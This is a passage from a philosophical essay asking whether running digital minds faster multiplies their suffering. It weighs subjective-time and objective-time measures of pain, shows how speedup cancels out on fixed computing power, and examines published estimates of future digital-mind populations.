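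Rethink Priorities has used flicker-fusion rates in weighing the welfare of different species. In 2020 Schukraft estimated a 70% chance that there are morally relevant differences in the rate of subjective experience across the animal kingdom. In *Why I’m skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights*, Mogensen suggests 10 to 30% instead, though he says his view isn't very stable. He is more doubtful than Schukraft that such differences matter morally, but not that they exist. If he is right, we should give flycatchers less weight than Schukraft's estimate suggests, and leatherback turtles more.

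Flicker fusion is an indirect measure of a mind's speed. Arstila and Phillips explain slowed time by faster thoughts, which needn't sharpen vision, so on their theory a high flicker-fusion rate is weak evidence about felt duration. The rate also changes for reasons unrelated to a mind's speed. According to Stetson and colleagues, many medications affect it. In their own experiment, the shortest readable period of alternation averaged about 47 milliseconds for people tested by day and 33 milliseconds for a different group tested at night, but this doesn't mean the night group's minds ran 40% faster.

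A fast visual system also doesn't imply that an animal processes pain quickly. Flies need quick eyes to catch prey and avoid being eaten, but their pain signals, if they feel any pain, could run at a different speed. The range in the table, from the turtle to the fastest insects, is about 23-fold, small compared with the thousandfold speedups people imagine for digital minds.

### Speeding up the whole mind

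In both the accidents and the animal studies, one process runs fast relative to another. A falling climber thinks quickly relative to the events around her, and a dragonfly's eyes can follow the flicker of a light that looks steady to a person. But when an upload runs faster, its thoughts, perceptions, memories and pains all speed up by the same factor, so nothing inside it becomes faster relative to anything else.

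Someone in that position may have no sense of being fast or slow. Arstila describes a patient with Parkinson's disease who moved extremely slowly but told his doctor, William Goody, that his movements seemed normal unless he looked at a clock. He said the clock on the ward seemed to be going exceptionally fast. The parallel isn't perfect, because his thoughts may not have slowed as much as his movements, but he noticed the difference only by comparing himself with something outside himself.

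Our sense of normal speed can also shift. In another experiment that Arstila describes, people pressed a key and saw a flash after a short delay. They got used to the delay until the flash seemed to come as they pressed the key. When the researchers removed the delay, the flash seemed to come before they pressed it. Arstila uses this to explain why coffee doesn't make the world seem to move in slow motion. Coffee acts gradually, so we adjust. An upload recently copied from a person might adjust to its new speed in the same way.

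The table compares what the two theories imply for an upload at r = 1,000. It gives each quantity as a multiple of its value for the original person.

| Quantity | In a virtual world at its own speed | Watching the outside world |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thoughts relative to the events it perceives | 1 | 1,000 |
| Thoughts per clock second | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Frames per clock second | 1,000 | 1,000 |
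| Share of clock time filled with pain, if there are gaps between frames | 1 | 1 |

For the last row, we assume that the program also reproduces the frames. Bursts and gaps of 50 milliseconds then both shrink to 0.05 milliseconds, so pain still fills half of each second, and the upload doesn't get even the doubling that the gap model allows. The middle rows do give a multiplier of 1,000, but only because everything in the upload happens a thousand times as often per clock second. This multiplier just restates the upload's speed, and we would still need a reason to think that speed makes its pain worse.

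We also could not find out by asking the upload. If we ran the same program with the same inputs at r = 1 and at r = 1,000, in a virtual world that kept pace with it, the upload would give the same answer about how long its pain had felt, though the answer would arrive a thousand times sooner in the faster run.

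## Whether a stretch of pain has an amount

If an hour of pain feels longer than a minute of it, the felt length seems to be part of the pain, just as its intensity is. Lee calls this idea the Phenomenal Metric view and argues that it is false. The view holds that every stretch of experience has a "phenomenal duration", a part of what the experience is like that has to do with how long it feels. Phenomenal duration belongs to whole stretches and comes in at least rough amounts, so one stretch can have twice as much of it as another.

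A felt length would be ideal for measuring suffering, because we could add up a pain's intensity over that length and the total would depend only on how the pain felt. Without a felt length, anyone who multiplies intensity by a length of time has to explain why that length matters.

### Against a built-in felt length

Some of Lee's evidence comes from an illusion called the oddball effect. Researchers show people a series of identical images and then one that is larger or moving. The odd image seems to last longer, even though every image is shown for the same length of time. Pariyadath and Eagleman found in 2007 that when an odd sound seemed to last longer, a light flickering at the same time did not seem to flicker more slowly. If experience had a single built-in measure of length, the illusion should have stretched everything the person was experiencing, including the flicker.

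A defender could reply that each sense has its own measure. Lee asks how many separately stretchable streams consciousness would then contain. That is a fair question about people, but it matters less for an upload, because running the whole program r times faster would stretch every stream by the same factor, however many there were.

Lee's account of how experience represents time is a bigger problem for the Phenomenal Metric view. Suppose you hear one note and then another. On the "extensional" view, your experience is a process with parts, and you hear the first note in one part and the second in the next. On the "atomic" view, which Lee holds, a single experience presents the first note as coming before the second, without having shorter experiences as parts, much as a musical score shows the order of the notes all at once.

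Lee thinks the atomic view fits how the brain processes time. To detect movement, the brain has to combine earlier and later patterns of light on the retina into one representation. He argues that we experience the result of this process. If so, our stream of consciousness is a series of units, which can overlap. Each unit can present an event as long or short, but the series has no felt length of its own.

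Phillips writes in *The significance of temporal experience* that the psychologist William Stern gave perhaps the first clear statement of the extensional view in 1897, and several philosophers defend it today. If they are right, Lee's main argument fails, but the Phenomenal Metric view doesn't follow, because experience could unfold in parts without those parts having a built-in felt length.

Another way to save the view is to equate felt length with the amount of information passing through experience. Lee replies that the brain may use information as a cue to how much time has passed, but a cue is different from what it indicates. A creature with rich experiences and no internal clock would take in plenty of information without any sense of duration. Another might track time with a dedicated clock that didn't use the information. Ordinary experience also counts against the proposal. Closing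 your eyes removes a huge amount of information, but time doesn't seem to speed up. Hearing picks out finer details in time than vision does, yet time doesn't seem to pass more slowly in hearing.

### Quickly and Slowly

Lee imagines two people, Slowly and Quickly, whose normal experiences of time differ. A one-second event feels to Slowly the way a two-second event feels to Quickly. Their names describe how time passes for them, so Slowly has the faster mind. If both were runs of the same program, Slowly's would run twice as fast as Quickly's.

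The difference is hard to explain because neither of them is misperceiving anything. In a 2013 draft, Lee suggests that we might experience durations relative to the speed of some process inside us. In a 2017 chapter, *Making sense of subjective time*, he examines a simple version of this idea and, according to Phillips, finds serious problems with it.

Suppose that Quickly and Slowly both have a constant pain of the same intensity for five minutes by the clock. If the atomic view is correct, how a stretch of pain feels is just how its units feel, so the pains themselves don't differ. Slowly may have more thoughts during the five minutes, and may have the impression that more time has passed, but Lee treats these as separate mental states that accompany the pain.

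If Slowly also felt time dragging at each moment, every moment of the pain would be different. Lee argues that the rate at which time passes is not something Slowly and Quickly feel at each moment, so we can't add it up over the course of a pain. In his example, Slowly watches a film at double speed in one hour, while Quickly watches it at normal speed in two. (Lee's draft swaps the two viewers, which doesn't fit his definition.) Each scene could look exactly the same to both, even though time passes at different rates for them.

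This may not favour the objective-time view, even though that view also implies that the two pains are equally bad. We can match constant pains of different lengths in one mind too, as with Mogensen's one-second and two-second pains. The table therefore includes a fifteen-minute pain of Quickly's, which matches the five-minute one in this way.

| Constant pain of intensity 5 | Sum over objective time | Sum over subjective time, with Quickly's speed as the standard | Same as the first pain at every matched moment? |
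| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quickly, 5 minutes | 25 | 25 | – |
| Slowly, 5 minutes | 25 | 50 | Yes |
| Quickly, 15 minutes | 75 | 75 | Yes |

On both views, the fifteen-minute pain is three times as bad as the five-minute one. If matching moments made pains equally bad, both views would be wrong about this. So defenders of the objective-time view can't use the moment-by-moment match between Quickly's and Slowly's pains as evidence for their view. Defenders of the subjective-time view must also explain why Slowly's pain would be twice as bad when it feels no worse at any moment.

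Lee accepts that Quickly's two pains don't differ intrinsically. He argues that introspection doesn't contradict this, because we only assume that an hour of pain differs intrinsically from five minutes of it. People do act on that assumption. Lee cites a 1999 study by Read and Loewenstein in which, for some choices between future painful experiences, the value people gave each experience was linearly related to its duration.

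Lee's argument doesn't show that the two pains are equally bad. To conclude that, we would need a further principle, such as Vacchablogga's claim that the value of an experience depends only on what it is like to have it. We can doubt that claim without believing that pains have a built-in felt length. If two people have identical toothaches, there is twice as much pain as if only one did, though neither feels a double toothache. The length of a pain could matter in the same way as the number of people in pain, without anyone feeling the total. But we would still have to decide how to measure the length.

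### Clock time or a count

Clock time is the simplest choice. It makes fifteen minutes of pain worse than five, and it requires no theory of how experience represents time. The problem, as with Simone's replays, is that it makes the value of a life depend on its speed. *The Value of Time* (2015), a blog post, raises the same problem by imagining a choice before birth between two universes in which your life would go the same, except that in one everything would happen a trillion times as fast.

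The post's author is reluctant to say that the faster life is much worse, but thinks it may be reasonable to choose a second of torture that feels like an hour over an actual hour of torture, to get it over with. The author wonders whether these intuitions come from different pictures of time. If time really moves from past to future, it may make sense to want to get past a pain sooner. If past and future events are as real as events in other places, a pain that is over quickly is no less real than one that lasts.

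The second picture makes the subjective-time view easier to accept, but it doesn't rule out measuring pain by clock time, because two stretches of pain can be equally real and still differ in how long they last by the clock.

Counting units of experience would avoid the problem of the very fast life if both lives contained the same number of units. *The Value of Time* considers this but notes that experiences may not divide up this way.

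There is no obvious way to count Lee's units either. If each lasted 100 milliseconds and they came end to end, five minutes of pain would contain 3,000 of them. If they overlapped, with a new one starting every 10 milliseconds, it would contain 30,000. Lee thinks they may form "a kind of messy continuum", in which case there may be no definite number. For copies of a single program, we can count computational steps instead, but these steps aren't a common unit for minds of different designs.

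### How long the pain seemed afterwards

Lee does think that a pain can have a felt length in a weaker sense, which is how long it seems to have lasted when the subject looks back on it. He calls this the Retrospective View. It is a theory of what felt length is, and he doesn't recommend using it to measure how bad a pain was. We dread the pain itself, not a later impression that it was long.

Measuring suffering by how long it seems afterwards to have lasted would have strange results. Suppose you are about to have an hour of severe pain, and someone promises to make it seem very short as soon as it ends. Lee thinks this would hardly make the hour more acceptable. The impression can also change as time passes, so a single pain could have several lengths. If the pain was so disorienting that you have no idea how long it went on, it might have no length. An operator could prevent a digital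 mind from ever forming an impression by deleting the upload and restarting it from a copy saved before the pain.

If five minutes of pain seems longer to Slowly than to Quickly, and neither is mistaken, they must be detecting something that differs between the two cases. Lee suggests that it may be a relation between the pain's objective duration and the speed of the brain processes that track time.

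Multiplying that duration by that speed gives something very close to subjective time, so an engineer could still calculate subjective time even if Lee is right that pains have no built-in felt length. But it would then describe how the pain relates to the rest of the mind, so we couldn't justify using it as a measure of how the pain feels.

### Giving up exact sums

The most radical response is to accept that pains don't come in amounts. Lee warns that this would be a problem for hedonists, who judge outcomes by how much pleasure and pain they contain. It would also affect nearly every other theory of what matters, because they give those quantities some weight.

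Lee denies that stretches of experience have even a rough built-in length, so calling the amounts rough doesn't solve the problem. On this view, without some other measure, we couldn't say that an hour of constant pain is worse than a minute of it.

We could instead use several measures and rank two pains only when the measures don't conflict. Quickly's fifteen minutes are worse than Quickly's five by both clock time and subjective time. For an upload at r = 1,000, ten clock seconds of pain are at least as bad as ten seconds of equally intense pain in a person by both measures. But they are worse than a minute of the person's pain only by subjective time, so we couldn't rank those two. This method keeps many ordinary judgments but doesn't give us a number by which to multiply the upload's suffering.

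### Counting frustrated desires

Another approach measures harm by what people want. On this approach, pain is bad because the person in pain wants it to stop. A common version multiplies the strength of a frustrated desire by how long it lasts, so we still have to choose a measure of time. Mogensen notes that philosophers who hold such theories also treat duration as important. Dale Dorsey, for example, thinks longer-held desires matter more because they affect a person's welfare at more times.

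In *Desire, time and ethical weight*, Bostrom (2006) considers how to weigh desires when we can't satisfy them all. According to an AI-generated abstract, he thinks that longer-lasting desires have more ethical weight, that we should measure their duration in subjective time, and that desires that exist only while someone is unconscious have no weight.

Suppose an upload running at r = 1,000 and a person both want a war to end, and the war goes on for another year. The upload has then held its wish for 1,000 subjective years. If a wish's weight is proportional to its subjective duration, the upload's wish counts as much as the wishes of 1,000 people who want the war to end equally strongly.

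One objection to this is that speed doesn't make a wish more important. If two people both want to marry and have children, the wish isn't more important for the one who thinks faster. Likewise, if someone wants a war to end, what matters on many desire theories is whether it ends.

The objection is weaker when the desire is about the pain itself. Someone in agony wants the feeling to stop, and how badly this desire is frustrated seems to depend on how much more of the feeling there is. If so, we can't measure the frustration without knowing how to measure a stretch of pain.

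We could try to avoid this by asking what people would give up to escape each pain. In Lee's choice between two one-hour sessions of pain, most people would presumably give up more to avoid the one in which their brain runs twice as fast. But Lee thinks these preferences rest on a false assumption that the pains differ intrinsically, and that we should arguably revise them.

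## When speed raises total suffering and when it cancels out

Suppose a clock second of pain in an upload at r = 1,000 is a thousand times as bad as a clock second of the same pain in a person. A world of such uploads might still contain no more suffering than a world of slower ones, because the hardware that runs one upload at r = 1,000 could instead run a thousand at ordinary speed.

### Sharing out a fixed amount of computing power

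Let C be the available computing power in operations per second, and let k be the number of operations one mind needs for each subjective second. At speedup r, a mind gets through r subjective seconds in every physical second, so it uses kr operations per second. The hardware can then run

number of minds = C / (kr)

Each of these minds has r subjective seconds of experience per physical second, so together they have

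subjective seconds per physical second = r · C / (kr) = C / k

The speedup cancels out. If every mind is in pain of intensity i, the suffering in each physical second is

suffering by subjective time = i · C / k

suffering by objective time = i · C / (kr)

Speed makes no difference to this total on the subjective-time view. It lowers the total on the objective-time view, because the hardware runs fewer minds when they run faster, and each still contributes one second of pain per clock second.

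To put numbers on this, we need a value for k. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, an online essay, gives an estimate of about 10^15 operations per second for the human brain, roughly what a single Nvidia H100 chip can do. This is the bottom of Sandberg and Bostrom's range, so k could be far larger. A million H100s would give C = 10^21.

| | Ordinary speed (r = 1) | Fast (r = 1,000) |
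| --- | --- | --- |
| Operations per second for each mind | 10^15 | 10^18 |
| Number of minds | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Subjective seconds per physical second, all minds | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Objective seconds of experience per physical second, all minds | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

An estimate can easily count the same operations more than once. Dividing 10^21 by 10^15 shows that the hardware can run a million minds at human speed. Someone might then multiply by a thousand, because digital minds could be that much faster than people, and get a billion subjective seconds per physical second. But a million minds at that speed would need 10^24 operations per second, a thousand times what the hardware can do.

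Checking what k refers to avoids the mistake. If k is the number of operations per subjective second, C / k already gives the total subjective time, so it should not be multiplied by r. If k is the number of operations per clock second for a mind running at r = 1,000, then k is 10^18 in this example. Dividing C by k then gives 1,000 minds, and it is correct to multiply that by 1,000 to get the total subjective time.

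Shulman and Bostrom list rapid copying and subjective speed as separate ways in which digital minds could get far more well-being from the same resources than people do. On fixed hardware, extra copies and extra speed use the same supply of operations, so the two gains shouldn't be multiplied, and Shulman and Bostrom don't multiply them.

*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, an online critique, makes a related complaint about copying. Shulman and Bostrom define a "super-beneficiary" as a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being, and list rapid reproduction as one way to become one. The critique points out that a large number of digital minds could produce most of the world's well-being even if neither the individual minds nor the group were efficient.

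An upload at r = 1,000 has a thousand times as much subjective experience per clock second as a slow upload, but it also uses a thousand times as many operations, so it gets no more experience per operation. Shulman and Bostrom are right that speed lets a digital mind get more subjective life from its wealth than a person can, since a rich person can't pay to live two subjective years in one calendar year. But a fast digital mind doesn't have this advantage over a slow one.

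A lower k does raise the total. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy needed to keep one person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, producing 120 months of experience instead of one. The owner could get the same 120 subjective months by running a single mind at r = 10 for the year. The factor of 120 comes entirely from using less energy per month of experience, and multiplying it by ten for the faster mind would be a mistake.

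### Taking turns on one machine

The objective-time total also depends on the assumption that a slow mind feels its pain continuously. Slowing every mind to r = 1/1,000 would let the same hardware run a billion of them, and if each felt pain continuously, together they would accumulate a billion objective seconds of pain per physical second. To reduce suffering, an operator would then have to run as few minds as possible, as fast as possible.

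But computers often run many programs by switching between them. Suppose the hardware consists of 1,000 machines, each capable of 10^18 operations per second. Each machine could run one mind continuously at r = 1,000, or it could switch between 1,000 minds, running each at that speed for one millisecond of every second, so each mind averages r = 1.

If a mind feels nothing while it waits for its turn, each of the million minds is in pain for one millisecond of every second. Together they have 1,000 objective seconds of pain per physical second, the same as the thousand fast minds. If each mind instead had its own slow processor that never stopped, the total would be a million seconds.

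For a program that an operator pauses for 1,000 years, the best rule seemed to be not to count the time it spends waiting. Under that rule, whether faster minds mean less suffering depends on how the machine schedules its work. If slow minds take turns running at full speed, the waits between turns don't count, so speed cancels out on the objective-time view too.

### What stays the same when minds speed up

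So far we have assumed that computing power is fixed, as in a data centre that always runs at full capacity. Other questions about speed involve holding something else fixed, and they have different answers.

Suppose a company needs 1,000 subjective years of document checking, and the uploads who do it find it miserable. A thousand uploads would finish in a year at ordinary speed, or in about nine hours at r = 1,000. They go through the same 1,000 subjective years of misery either way. Tomasik and Stafforini had this case in mind when they compared fast and slow runs of one program. Measured in objective time, the misery falls from 1,000 mind-years to one at the higher speed.

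The total stays the same only if the uploads stop when the work is done. If the company fills the rest of the year with more work, the uploads will have suffered for a million subjective years by the end of the year. Forecasters would have to estimate whether faster work would create demand for more work.

Finally, suppose the number of minds is fixed and they run without pause. A law might allow each person only one upload, or someone might leave a single upload running on a computer in a cupboard. In a calendar year, a thousand uploads have 1,000 subjective years of experience at ordinary speed and a million at r = 1,000. On the subjective-time view, speed in this case multiplies suffering by the full factor of 1,000.

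The hardware also has to grow, from 10^18 to 10^21 operations per second. The owner could have used the extra hardware to run 999 more copies of each upload, which would have added as much subjective time. So even here, the extra suffering comes from extra computation, and the speedup is one way of using it.

| What stays fixed | Total by subjective time | Total by objective time | Computing power |
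| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computing power | Unchanged | Divided by r | Unchanged |
| Amount of mental work | Unchanged | Divided by r | r times as much, for 1/r of the time |
| Number of minds, running without pause | Multiplied by r | Unchanged | r times as much |

The objective-time column assumes that no mind spends time waiting for its turn.

Whether a mind is paused between tasks can decide which row applies. For example, an upload at r = 1,000 might answer people's questions. If the operator pauses it after each answer, its mental work depends on how many questions people ask, and speed adds nothing to the subjective total. If it stays awake while someone spends ten seconds typing, it waits for about two hours and 47 minutes of subjective time. If it finds waiting unpleasant, most of its suffering might come from these gaps, which feel longer the faster it runs.

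On the no-measure view, there may be no totals to compare, but we could still rank outcomes when clock time and subjective time don't conflict. In the table, speeding minds up doesn't increase suffering by either measure if computing power or the amount of work is fixed, and doesn't reduce it by either measure if the number of minds is fixed.

### When speed costs extra

The cancellation is exact only if a mind that runs twice as fast costs twice as much. Suppose the cost instead grows as r to the power a, so a mind at speedup r uses k · r^a of the computing budget. The budget then supports C / (k · r^a) minds, and

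subjective seconds per physical second = (C / k) · r^(1 − a)

If a is 1, the speedup cancels as before. If a is greater than 1, faster minds have less subjective time in total. With a = 1.2, a mind at r = 1,000 uses about 3,980 times as much of the budget as one at ordinary speed, so a budget that supports a million ordinary minds supports only 251 fast ones. Together, the fast minds have about 251,000 subjective seconds per physical second, about a quarter of what the ordinary minds would have.

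| Fixed budget, r = 1,000 | Number of minds | Subjective seconds per physical second | Compared with a million minds at r = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a = 1 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | The same |
| a = 1.2 | 251 | 251,000 | About a quarter |
| a = 2 | 1 | 1,000 | A thousandth |

The last row is more plausible than it looks. According to *Reversible Logic Devices*, a set of slides about circuits designed to waste very little energy, the entropy such a circuit produces per second grows with the square of its speed. If engineers sped up minds by running these circuits faster, and cooling was the limit, *a* would be about 2. They could keep *a* close to 1 by using more circuits instead, as long as the work could be divided among them.

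Existing AI services also provide some evidence that faster output costs more to provide. Anthropic's *Fast mode* offers the same language models at up to 2.5 times the usual output speed for a higher price, although a price can reflect what customers will pay as well as what a service costs to run. It is generally easier to serve more users than to serve one user faster. If a system needs 20 milliseconds for each token, it can produce at most 50 tokens a second for any one reply, but it can work on many replies at once.

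This extra computation affects the other cases differently. If the amount of work is fixed, the uploads still experience the same subjective time, but at a = 1.2 and r = 1,000 the company uses about four times as much computation. If the number of minds is fixed, their subjective time still grows by a factor of 1,000, provided that someone pays for 3,980 times as much hardware.

Memory pushes in the other direction. As AI Impacts notes, a faster mind needs about the same amount of memory as a slower one, so each mind has a fixed cost that doesn't depend on its speed. Let p be the cost of the computing for one subjective second, m the cost of one mind's memory for one physical second, and B the budget for each physical second. Then

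subjective seconds per physical second = B · r / (m + p · r)

On a fixed budget, total subjective time increases with speed, r, because a few fast minds need less memory than many slow ones. If memory and computing cost the same at ordinary speed, speeding minds up could nearly double that total, but no more.

The effect is probably tiny for humanlike emulations running at ordinary speeds or faster. Hanson's middle estimate is that memory and computing would cost the same at a ten-billionth of human speed, so memory would be only about a ten-billionth of the cost at human speed. Doubling the speed would almost double the total subjective time only for minds much slower than a ten-billionth of human speed.

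### Counting speed again in a mind's moral weight

People who set priorities between species often give each one a moral weight, a number by which they multiply its welfare. If we give a fast mind a higher weight because it is fast, and also measure its pain in subjective time, we count its speed twice.

In *The Subjective Experience of Time*, Schukraft (2020) argues that animals with faster subjective experience have a greater capacity for welfare, meaning that their lives can go better or worse overall. He also treats speed as a multiplier on every pain and pleasure an animal actually has. A commenter, MichaelStJules, worried about using capacity for welfare as a moral weight. He couldn't imagine giving a being more inherent weight because it lives longer or has more subjective time, when the calculation already adds up its welfare over that time. He proposed replacing objective time with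 subjective time and changing nothing else.

Schukraft agreed that speed shouldn't affect moral status, meaning how much a given amount of a being's welfare matters. He wrote that someone's welfare "shouldn't be worth more (less) just because she has more (less) of it". But he accepted that speed can affect capacity for welfare over a lifetime. If two species live equally long by the clock and one has faster experiences, more welfare is at stake in each life of the faster species, so we should prioritize improving those lives. He added that people who find this confusing could talk only about the welfare that animals actually have.

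The two of them don't disagree about how much a pain should count, and the upload shows why. Suppose it has a pain of intensity 5 for ten clock seconds at r = 1,000. On the subjective-time view, we can calculate its suffering in two equivalent ways:

5 · 10,000 subjective seconds = 50,000

(5 · 1,000) · 10 clock seconds = 50,000

The second line includes speed in the upload's weight and measures the pain's duration in clock time. Both lines are correct. But giving the upload a weight of 1,000 and also counting 10,000 subjective seconds counts speed twice, which multiplies the total by r squared instead of r and gives 50 million.

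For animals the error is smaller but could still change priorities. Schukraft estimates that songbirds and honeybees have two to ten times as many subjective moments per second as people do. Counting this twice would give them four to 100 times the weight.

Someone might defend the squared multiplier as a moral view. Schukraft notes in the post that some philosophers think a being's moral status depends partly on its capacity for welfare. If speed raises capacity and capacity raises status, each unit of a fast mind's suffering matters more, and there are more units. This is coherent, but it implies that speeding up an upload a thousandfold makes any toothache it then has matter a thousand times as much, even though the experience is exactly the same. Few people drawn to the subjective-time view would accept that, since much of that view's appeal comes from the idea that Simone's replays contain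 equal suffering at every speed.

MichaelStJules also mentioned empty individualism, the view that each moment of experience belongs to a separate individual. On that view, nobody lasts long enough to have a lifetime capacity for welfare, so moral weight could depend only on how good or bad a being can feel at a moment. A faster mind would then contain more of these individuals per second, each with the same moral weight as one in a slower mind.

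The two kinds of double counting can also combine. With C = 10^21 and k = 10^15, the hardware produces a million subjective seconds per physical second, however fast the minds run. Someone who multiplied a million minds by 1,000 for their speed, and again by 1,000 for their moral weight, would get a trillion, which is a million times too high.

### What speed changes when the total stays the same

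A thousand fast uploads and a million slow ones can have the same total subjective time, but in one calendar year each fast upload lives through 1,000 subjective years, while each slow one lives through only one. Shulman and Bostrom cite the philosopher Derek Parfit's remark that it is hard to imagine one life millions of times as much worth living as the best human life. A miserable life that lasts a million subjective years is much easier to imagine, and an upload at r = 1,000,000 could have one in a single calendar year.

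Speed matters to anyone who helps minds one at a time. Suppose rescuers can free only one upload from constant pain. Freeing one at r = 1,000 prevents a thousand times as much subjective suffering per clock second as freeing an equally unhappy upload at ordinary speed. If the rescuers can instead shut down a fixed amount of hardware, the speed of the minds on it makes no difference.

Speed also leaves less time to step in, because each second of delay adds more subjective pain. An operator who checks once a day might find that an upload at r = 1,000 has been in agony for more than two and a half subjective years. Bostrom and Yudkowsky's example of a four-year prison sentence shows the same gap between calendar and subjective time. At r = 1,000, four calendar years would last 4,000 subjective years, and four subjective years would pass in about a day and a half.

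Delays in stopping the suffering can undo the cancellation. Suppose an upload has ten subjective years of painful work to do, and people take a week to notice the pain and stop it. At ordinary speed, the upload suffers for a week. At r = 1,000, it finishes all ten years in less than four days, before anyone stops it. The fast run contains more than 500 times as much subjective suffering, though the two would have been equal if nobody had intervened. Measured in objective time, the fast run still contains less suffering. A monitoring program that ran as fast as the upload could remove most of the difference.

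How the suffering is spread also matters. If the pain in our example adds up to a million subjective hours, the slow uploads could have an hour each, while the fast ones would have 1,000 hours each, or about six weeks without relief. These are equally bad if we simply add up suffering, but the fast uploads' situation is worse if we give priority to the worst off, or if we think many short pains can't outweigh a few terrible ones. The total itself could also change, because an upload in pain for six weeks might be worn down until each moment hurts more, or might get used to the pain so that each moment hurts less.

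Speed can also affect who is harmed. Shulman and Bostrom note that the benefits of running faster can go to minds that already exist, which makes speed especially relevant to person-affecting views. On a strict version, we have duties only to those who already exist, so speeding up an existing upload that is in pain would wrong it, but using the same hardware to create 999 new uploads in pain might wrong nobody. Shulman and Bostrom also describe views that give us strong reasons not to create miserable lives, and on those views both choices would be wrong. If the new uploads are exact copies, it is unclear whether they are new individuals or further instances of the same one.

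The slower option could be worse in other ways. If the operator deletes every upload at the end of the year, running a million slow uploads causes a thousand times as many deaths as running a thousand fast ones. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that if death is bad in itself, rapid turnover of digital minds adds to the harm per year of life.

When uploads run at different speeds, counting heads can be badly misleading. Suppose half of the hardware runs 500 uploads at r = 1,000, and the other half runs 500,000 at ordinary speed. The fast uploads make up about 0.1% of the population. If everyone is in equally intense pain, the fast uploads account for half of the suffering by subjective time, but only about 0.1% by objective time.

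## How published estimates of future minds treat speed

Some estimates of future minds are head counts, while others count operations or welfare. A head count doesn't show whether the minds run at human speed or a thousand times faster. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom 2003) starts from the number of operations that future computers could perform. Shulman and Bostrom list ways in which digital minds could get more welfare than people do from the same resources. For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 experts how quickly the welfare capacity of digital minds would grow. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller 2026) counts individuals, with one method based on demand and another on computing power.

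| Estimate | What it counts | How speed enters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bostrom's 2003 paper | Lives that computers could support | Not at all |
| Shulman and Bostrom | Welfare per unit of resources | Once, as one of nine routes, with no total |
| Caviola and Saad | Collective capacity for welfare | Each expert decided |
| Shiller, by computing power | Minds that could run at once | Only through the cost of a subjective second |
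| Shiller, by use | Individuals | Not in the main count, once in a weighted version |

### Counting operations

Bostrom assumed that a computer powered by one star could perform 10^42 operations per second, and that a human brain performs about 10^17. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10^13 stars. Together they could run

10^13 · 10^42 / 10^17 = 10^38 minds at human speed

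He concluded that each century of delay in colonizing the supercluster costs about 10^38 potential lives.

Bostrom didn't include a speedup, and adding one wouldn't change the number of lives. At r = 1,000 the same computers could run only 10^35 minds at once, but each would live 100 subjective years in about five weeks, so there would still be 10^38 lives per century. On the objective-time view, though, each of these lives would contain a thousandth as much pleasure and pain.

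Shiller's second method works in the same way. It multiplies the world's total computing power by the fraction that people might use for digital minds, then divides by the operations needed for one subjective second. In one example, the world's computers can perform 2 × 10^25 operations per second in 2050, and 0.1% of that capacity is used for digital minds. If a subjective second takes 10^18 operations, this is enough for 20,000 minds at human speed. (Shiller writes two thousand, but the figures give 20,000.) Multiplying the result by a speedup would count the same operations twice.

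For the actual estimates, Shiller uses five scenarios for the growth of computing power. In the moderate one, total capacity reaches about 3.25 × 10^25 operations per second by 2050. If 0.01% of this goes to digital minds, the number of minds depends heavily on what we assume one of them needs:

| Standard for one subjective second | Operations | Minds in 2030 | Minds in 2050 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
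| Human brain | 10^15 | 62,000 | 3.3 million |
| Llama-2 7B, a small language model | 1.4 × 10^12 | 44 million | 2.3 billion |

With a more optimistic scenario and 0.1% of computing power, the language-model standard gives 284 billion minds in 2050.

The second row contains a hidden assumption about speed. Shiller treats 100 processed tokens as one second of a mind's life. A language model has no original brain to set its ordinary speed, so the figure of 100 is a convention.

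We could instead define a subjective second as the amount of text a person speaks in a second. A token is about three-quarters of an English word, so 100 tokens a second is 75 words a second, about 30 times as fast as a person speaks. By this definition, a subjective second takes only about 3.3 tokens. The change in definition raises the estimate for 2050 from 2.3 billion minds to about 70 billion, although the computers are doing exactly the same work.

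Shiller's estimate for a larger model, Llama-3 405B, also contains an arithmetic error. Shiller estimates that the model needs 8 × 10^14 operations for 100 tokens, but the rule behind that figure, two operations per parameter for each token, gives 8 × 10^13. Correcting this would allow ten times as many minds by that standard.

### Counting minds by what people use them for

Shiller's other method asks what people would want digital minds for. It covers friends, tutors, pets, assistants, employees, researchers, soldiers and several other roles.

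Shiller uses "digital mind" more loosely than we have so far. A system qualifies, conscious or not, if it shows enough of five traits: stable goals, a consistent personality, the ability to act in a complex environment, the ability to learn and grow, and flexible intelligence. Shiller is therefore estimating how many systems might look like candidates for moral concern, and the number that can suffer could be much smaller.

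Shiller considered counting operations or welfare instead of individuals. Counting operations avoids the question of where one mind ends and another begins, but we would still need to know what a given number of operations amounts to and how heavily people use their hardware. Counting welfare would require predicting the inner workings of systems that nobody has designed, and theories of welfare might still disagree about the same system. Individuals are easier to count if we define them by their roles. If one model on one cluster of chips acts as a friend to 100 people, Shiller counts 100 friends.

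For each role, Shiller estimates ranges for when a good enough product might appear, how many people might want one, how quickly they would adopt it, and what share of the products would qualify as minds. A computer then draws values from these ranges many times. For robot pets, for example, no suitable product ever appears in half of the draws. In the rest, one arrives around 2028 to 2032, and most likely between 0.25% and 2% of potential customers buy one at first.

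Adding up all the roles gives the following totals:

| Year | Median | Mean | High estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2030 | 4.8 million | 265 million | 2.3 billion |
| 2035 | 253 million | 2.5 billion | 20 billion |
| 2050 | 1.3 billion | 12 billion | 91 billion |

Shiller summarizes this as possibly hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050. The median for 2030 is much lower, but it rises about fiftyfold by 2035. The high estimate adds up the 97.5th percentile for every role, so it corresponds to every kind of digital mind becoming very popular at once.

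The means are at least about ten times the medians because a few unlikely scenarios contain enormous numbers of minds. For example, the median number of virtual employees in 2050 is zero, since companies may well automate office work without using anything like a person, but the mean is about 1.3 billion.

None of these totals accounts for speed. A virtual friend that someone talks to for six hours a week counts as one mind, and so does a digital researcher that works day and night at ten times human speed.

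### The same estimate with and without speed

Shiller does include speed in a second set of charts, which compare how much each kind of mind might matter. The weight of each kind is

number of minds · subjective hours per year · mindedness score

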